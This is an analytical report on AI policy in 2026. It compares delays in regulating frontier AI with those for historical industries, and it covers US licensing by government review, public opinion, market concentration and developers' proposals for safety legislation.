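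OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad release.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. He makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created such a system but argues that the steps together did, because the government was now setting the standards for new models, influencing who could use them first and deciding when the public could have them. After what happened to Anthropic, a company could hardly treat a government request as optional.

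Conner works for a left-leaning research organisation that often criticises Trump, but a right-leaning technology think tank reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as involuntary preapproval in practice.

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Developers can submit closed models for review, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the framework does not restrict open models once they are released for anyone to download. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were still keeping the details private.

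This secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June ban had more to do with an existing feud, which began when Anthropic tried to limit military uses of its models. The later agreement with Anthropic makes retaliation a less complete explanation but does not rule it out.

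Fortune (2026) reports a different worry among smaller developers, that the rules could entrench the companies that help shape them. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework. Chicago's gas companies and the early airlines benefited from official permission in a similar way.

The June ban passes two of the three tests for effective regulation. It legally bound Anthropic, though a court might have struck it down, and it changed what the company did. It fails the third test because the change did not last: the government lifted the ban after 18 days.

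Government review before release has lasted longer, but no published rule requires it. Like AT&T's Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, it does not count as regulation. The strongest argument for counting it is the Chicago gas agreement of 1906, which the gas company also accepted under threat. But that agreement was a binding contract with a fixed price, while Anthropic's main commitments appeared in its own announcement.

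The United States therefore has something close to licensing but does not yet have effective regulation. That could change if even one developer refused a review and the government lawfully blocked its model until it agreed to the review, because the requirement would then be binding in practice.

### What voters want

The American awareness date is 2023, because public concern about AI rose quickly that year. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and thousands of people signed it.

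Public support for AI rules has stayed high. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that a majority were still uneasy about the pace.

Elections show how much people care about the opinions they give in polls. Before the November 2026 midterms, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

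Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, that groups favouring safety rules did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

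No single law would resolve the voters' complaints, which range from electricity bills to children's chatbots and cyberattacks. Requiring safety frameworks, for example, will not lower electricity bills. The election is good evidence of public awareness, but weaker evidence that Congress will agree on rules for frontier developers.

### Six milestones in four jurisdictions

An online study of regulatory lag tracked six AI milestones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, driverless cars and the protein-prediction system AlphaFold 2, in the United States, the EU, Britain and China. For each milestone, it recorded when the ability appeared, when each government first formally recognised it, and when a binding rule took effect. Observation stopped on 31 December 2025, and the study treated any milestone without a binding rule by then as censored, meaning that its full lag was still unknown.

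Officials usually recognised a new ability quickly but took much longer to produce a rule, as they had in the older industries. China was the fastest on every milestone that had led to a rule. For driverless cars, China took nine and a half months and the United States took two years. None of the four governments had a binding rule for AI systems like AlphaFold 2, which could help someone design dangerous proteins.

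The study gives two medians for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The larger one comes from a version of the analysis that combined some related milestones. With only six milestones, combining some of them can easily change the median this much. For instance, if five waits lasted 5, 8, 12, 30 and 40 months, the median would be 12, but counting the two shortest as one case would raise it to 21.

Combining some of the waits avoids counting one government decision twice. For example, China's rules of August 2023 ended the wait for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wait for GPT-4 was shorter, at five months rather than eight and a half, because GPT-4 came out later, not because officials had sped up.

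The study's figures for the EU are also inconsistent. It gives a range of 32.1 to 62.2 months in one place and a minimum of about 62 months in another. The 32.1-month figure matches the time from ChatGPT's release to August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose AI began.

Neither the United States nor Britain has a median, because too many of their waits had not ended by the cut-off. The choice of date also affected the US result, since California's SB 53 took effect the next day. Britain still has no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles to come first.

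The study concludes that governments have responded to AI much faster than to earlier technologies such as aviation and telephones. But it exaggerates the difference, because it measures the older delays from the first flight and the first telephone patent, and because it counts any binding rule as a response to AI but only the creation of a major regulatory system as a response to the older technologies.

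### Dates for frontier AI

The delays below are in months from ChatGPT's release, because whole years are too coarse for such recent events.

| Jurisdiction | Awareness | First law | Effective | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy only | March 2023 | Already in force | March 2023 | 4 months |
| China | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 8.5 months |
| EU, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2025, or August 2026 with penalties | 32 or 44 months |
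| California | 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026, provisional | 37 months |
| United States, federal | 2023 | None | None by December 2026 | More than 48 months |

The date for China is the firmest, because companies needed approval before they could open their chatbots to the public. The EU's date depends on whether a duty counts before companies can be fined for ignoring it. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice for complying with the AI Act, while Meta refused. This suggests the duties influenced some developers before the fines became available.

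California's date is provisional because Congress could still override SB 53, and because it is hard to tell how much the law has changed what companies do. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 turned those promises into legal duties and added incident reports.

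## How well do the historical cases fit frontier AI?

The historical cases fit frontier AI unevenly. They are most useful for judging how long governments take to control a dominant firm's prices and conduct, but AI has no settled dominant firm, and most proposed AI rules concern safety. Weak regulators and divided government caused many of the delays in the American cases and are still obstacles. The largest developers are asking for regulation, as AT&T and Chicago's electric company once did, but American politicians now also worry that strict rules would help China.

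### Is the market concentrated?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Estimates for AI models in 2026 differ widely:

| What researchers counted | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models through OpenRouter, an online marketplace | 19% | About 1,150 |
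| The market for running language models | 34% (OpenAI) | 2,086 |
| Companies' spending on direct access to models | 55% (Anthropic) | About 4,100 |

The OpenRouter figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, which cautions that a single platform cannot represent the whole market. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the estimate of 2,086, down from 4,558 in early 2023. It calls the market "moderately concentrated", but uses an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. American merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so a market at 2,086 still counts as highly concentrated.

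The spending shares come from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, whose report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* draws on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. According to a Chinese news report by 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, Menlo found that Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while OpenAI had 31 percent and Google 9. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason to treat the estimate with some caution.

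Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers measure how much text the models process, while others measure how much customers spend on them. In Menlo's figures, open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 19 percent of the text that American companies processed but earned only 4 percent of the spending, because they cost about $0.13 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Spending is the better guide to market power because it shows which suppliers customers choose even when much cheaper ones exist.

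But market shares in AI can change quickly. Google's share of this spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in one year, while Standard Oil took about three decades to lose a little over 20 percentage points. Wider measures disagree on whether AI is becoming more concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that use of open models had spread to many more developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which counts business relationships instead of sales, found concentration rising even as more companies joined the industry.

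The cost of training favours large firms. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If training a model costs $5 billion and serving each customer costs $100 a year, one developer would spend $10 billion to train a model and serve 50 million customers for a year. Two developers that each trained a model would spend $15 billion to serve the same customers. Rival gas companies duplicated costs in the same way when they laid separate pipes under the same streets.

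Gas pipes lasted for decades, but a leading model may keep its lead for only a few months before its developer must pay for another. Competitors can also follow at much lower cost. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that could run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Earlier estimates in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Cheaper kerosene and telegrams probably weakened public pressure to control Standard Oil and Western Union, and cheaper AI could likewise weaken pressure to regulate AI companies.

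Anthropic may have become dominant in one part of the market in 2026, but one survey is not enough to establish when. The forecast of a 20 percent chance of effective regulation within five years starts from the date of dominance, so starting it at ChatGPT's release would count four years of competition as years of failed regulation. The three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power, may better qualify as dominant because together they hold 63 percent of their market.

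### Prices then, safety now

Most rules in the older cases controlled what a firm charged, whom it served or how it treated competitors. AI laws mostly require developers to test their models, report incidents and prevent theft or misuse. A government could achieve all of this without reducing any company's market share.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, thinks the older cases still show what to regulate. In Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI*, he argues that governments regulated the effects of railroads and telegraphs, such as high rates, dangerous working conditions and unfair access, rather than the tracks and wires themselves. He would treat AI the same way, and he names monopoly and lost jobs as two effects it shares with the Industrial Revolution. He fears that companies that control the data could also control the future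 of AI.

This approach works for many ordinary uses of AI. If a hiring program discriminates, a regulator can act against the employer. It works less well when a model can help anyone attack a computer network. The attacker may be anonymous or abroad, and if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Wheeler wrote before ChatGPT and doubted that thinking machines were close, so he had less reason to consider this problem. Governments have also regulated a technology directly when its failure could kill people, as American officials have done by certifying aircraft since the 1920s.

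Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the comparison with aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he likened AI models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted the government to be able to block a model over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He said the most powerful systems might later need the stricter treatment given to nuclear materials.

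If he is right, the better comparison is safety regulation, which arrived much sooner than control of market power. But the fast cases involved dangers that were easy to see, such as plane crashes. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are, so a regulator would often have to block a model because of what it might do.

In the RAND study of four earlier technologies, Vermeer concludes that no single precedent fits every way AI could develop. If AI is dangerous and requires great resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful model. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering are a closer match. AI with minimal risks could follow the lighter approach used for the internet. Vermeer advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

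The evidence on costs supports two of these comparisons. The newest models need enormous data centres, which governments can find and inspect, but a year or so later, models with similar abilities may run on equipment that millions of people own. Nuclear-style controls might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it.

A forecaster should choose a different reference class for each kind of rule:

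| Kind of AI rule | Closest past cases | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Control of prices, access or company structure | Railroads, Standard Oil, Google | No AI developer has held a stable position for long |
| Testing and approval before release | Aircraft, nuclear reactors | The danger is harder to see, and users can copy software |
| Limits on how fast developers improve their models | Genetic engineering | Scientists, not large companies, did most of the early work |

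Genetic engineering is an encouraging but narrow precedent for slowing AI development. Scientists voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974, and the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were mandatory only for researchers with federal funding, who had far less money at stake than an AI developer does.

### Old statutes and a small group of developers

Governments can respond to AI with laws and agencies that did not exist when the railroads became dominant. Italy used a privacy law against OpenAI within four months, and the US government used export controls against Anthropic. Existing laws allow a faster first response, but they may not suit the problem, and a court may later rule that an agency exceeded its powers.

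The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how a proposed testing law could repeat an old failure. The law would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the office missed its deadline. For example, if five developers each released six models a year and CAISI could test only 20, ten of the 30 would reach the public without a completed test.

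This resembles the railroad commission before 1906, which could investigate rates but not set them. Control of AI could come faster, though, because there are fewer companies to supervise. State electricity commissions had to supervise hundreds, while the institute counts only about five frontier developers, so the government could run the tests itself without building a huge agency.

### China and campaign money

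Competition with another country had little influence on American rules for railroads, oil or telephones, but it is now one of the main arguments against regulating AI. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies themselves should make AI safe.

Estimates of China's position vary with the measure. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that *Artificial Intelligence* counted in 2025, and American organisations released 68. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese developers have stayed close behind with much less equipment, so American politicians can cite figures that make the American lead look safe or fragile.

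Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because fear of foreign competition led Congress to make one agency both promote and regulate the industry for about 20 years. Rivalry with China could similarly lead to rules that protect the public only where they do not slow development much. China has regulated its own chatbots despite this rivalry, so the rivalry does not prevent all regulation, and governments mostly choose whether to use it as an argument against new rules.

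Campaign spending could also lengthen the delay, though the AI industry now funds both sides. Leading the Future, a group backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safety rules. When Standard Oil gave $250,000 in 1896, no comparable donor in its industry funded the other side. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms, which suggests money alone will not keep Congress from acting.

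The next Congress still faces a Republican president. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects Democratic control to improve the chances of legislation that has largely stalled. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a reason to pass lighter rules that Trump might accept. A weak compromise would bring a first law sooner, but an effective one could still take a long time, as it did after the Interstate Commerce Act.

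### Ten years of delay, six generations or fifty

In June 2026 Amodei argued that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. Technological change was once slow enough to give governments time to adjust. Wheeler's example is the mechanical spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe. If governments no longer have that time, past delays might seem useless for forecasting.

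OpenAI's releases show how much can happen in ten years. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and had released GPT-6 by September 2026. It also releases smaller updates. It gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners in late June 2026, and by mid-November customers were using GPT-6.2, at least two releases later.

| Pace used | Average gap | Steps in ten years |
|---|---|---|
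| From GPT-4 to GPT-6 | 21 months | About 6 |
| From GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 13 months | About 9 |
| From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 | Under 2.5 months | About 50 |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a generation. OpenAI chooses version numbers partly for marketing, and the last row extrapolates ten years from less than five months of releases. Even six generations would bring a lot of progress, because the two from GPT-4 to GPT-6 covered most of the progress since early chatbots.

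Much of the delay in regulating a technology comes from political and legal steps, which don't speed up when OpenAI releases models more often. Congressional elections are held every two years, a bill needs a majority and a signature, and a court case needs evidence and appeals. This is why earlier technologies that changed quickly did not have the longest delays. Past delays can therefore help predict when a law will arrive, but not what the technology will be able to do by then.

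Rapid progress can make a fixed threshold in a law outdated. A safety bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026 reportedly covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this threshold would eventually cover many startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Suppose a training run of that size costs $20 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. In ten years it would cost about $625,000, which a small startup could afford. Falling costs similarly made the price limits in early railroad charters useless.

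An agency that could update the threshold would solve part of this problem. Case-by-case enforcement is less promising, because a lawsuit over GPT-4 that took as long as the Google search case would have ended after GPT-6 went on sale.

The speed of AI development could also shorten the delay before regulation by producing more events that officials feel pressed to respond to, such as Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. New railroads rarely alarmed officials that quickly. But the executive order that followed the announcement relied on voluntary participation, so the attention did not lead to a binding rule.

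### When developers ask for rules

Amodei has asked for stricter measures as models have improved. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025 because, he later explained, nobody yet knew enough to target stricter rules well. In June 2026 the company proposed mandatory testing, with fines tied to worldwide revenue (Quartz, 2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for models' abilities to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

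*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block dangerous training runs and releases. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

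Other developers made similar requests that day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global agreement that humans must keep control. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law.

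Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. If audits and outside evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $40 million. Limiting the law to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as New York does, would keep the cost below 4 percent of revenue for any company it covers. It would also exempt small developers of dangerous open models, and such models worry some safety advocates.

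Critics who want stronger rules also distrust the developers. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's concerns did not lead him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with banking regulators, who have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. This objection is strongest against voluntary evaluation. Amodei's November plan would legally require evaluation, but its effect would still depend on the penalties.

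In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports most of the proposals but thinks they would gain too little time. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a highly uncertain model. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making advanced AI safe would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. Amodei considers a pause neither possible nor desirable.

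The dispute between Sacks and Lifland leaves Amodei's plan without an obvious majority and shows that asking for regulation does not remove opposition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders before the election.

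### What Vail and Insull got

AT&T's Theodore Vail and Chicago's Samuel Insull offered to accept price control in return for protection from competitors. Their bargains suggest testing a proposed rule for regulatory capture by asking whether it would keep competitors out and whether it would replace stricter control by someone else.

Amodei's plan passes much of that test. He has not asked for an exclusive market. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states are usually free to exceed, and that following the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Chicago's gas companies, by contrast, sought a state commission to escape stricter control by the city. But high compliance costs could still discourage new developers, and the largest companies could gain influence over the licensed testers.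 Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

The electricity case also suggests that an industry's request speeds up regulation once most of the industry supports it. Insull's 1898 proposal had little effect until nine years later, when the threat of public ownership led the rest of the industry to support it. AI developers have reached similar agreement much faster, and they may prefer federal rules to conflicting state laws or a complete pause.

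Congress passed a law quickly in AT&T's case, but no regulator actively controlled the company's interstate rates for the next 24 years. A request from industry can bring a law sooner without producing a capable regulator.

AI developers want relief from antitrust law, which Vail and Insull did not need. An agreement among competitors to slow AI development could violate that law. Saunders notes that the developers had asked for an antitrust bill and that Congress already had one. If the developers need an exemption, Congress could require independent testing in return, much as Britain in 1844 required railway companies to run a cheap daily train in return for powers they wanted.

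### Which causes carry over?

| Cause or condition | How well it carries over | Likely effect on the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators without staff or power | Well, although there are few frontier developers to supervise | Lengthens the wait for effective rules |
| Courts and divided powers | Well in the United States, less well in the EU or China | Lengthens it |
| Time needed to build a majority | Partly, since voters are already concerned but Congress and the president disagree | Lengthens the wait for a strong federal law |
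| Opposition from firms | Partly, because the largest developers want some rules while others resist them | Shortens the wait for a first law, but may weaken it |
| Doubt about which rule would work | More strongly than before, because tests for dangerous abilities are immature | Lengthens it |
| Falling prices | Well | Lengthens the wait for control of market power, with little effect on safety rules |
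| Danger that the public can see | Only partly so far | Shortens the wait for safety rules, especially after a serious accident |
| Rapid technical change | More strongly than before | Could go either way, because rules become outdated but new models cause alarm |
| Rivalry with another country | Poorly, except for nuclear power | Lengthens it in the United States |

The effect of rivalry with China is the hardest of these to judge. Most of the historical cases don't help predict it, and an agreement or a Chinese breakthrough could change it. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement on limits would remove a major argument against American regulation, while a Chinese lead would probably make Congress more reluctant to slow American companies.
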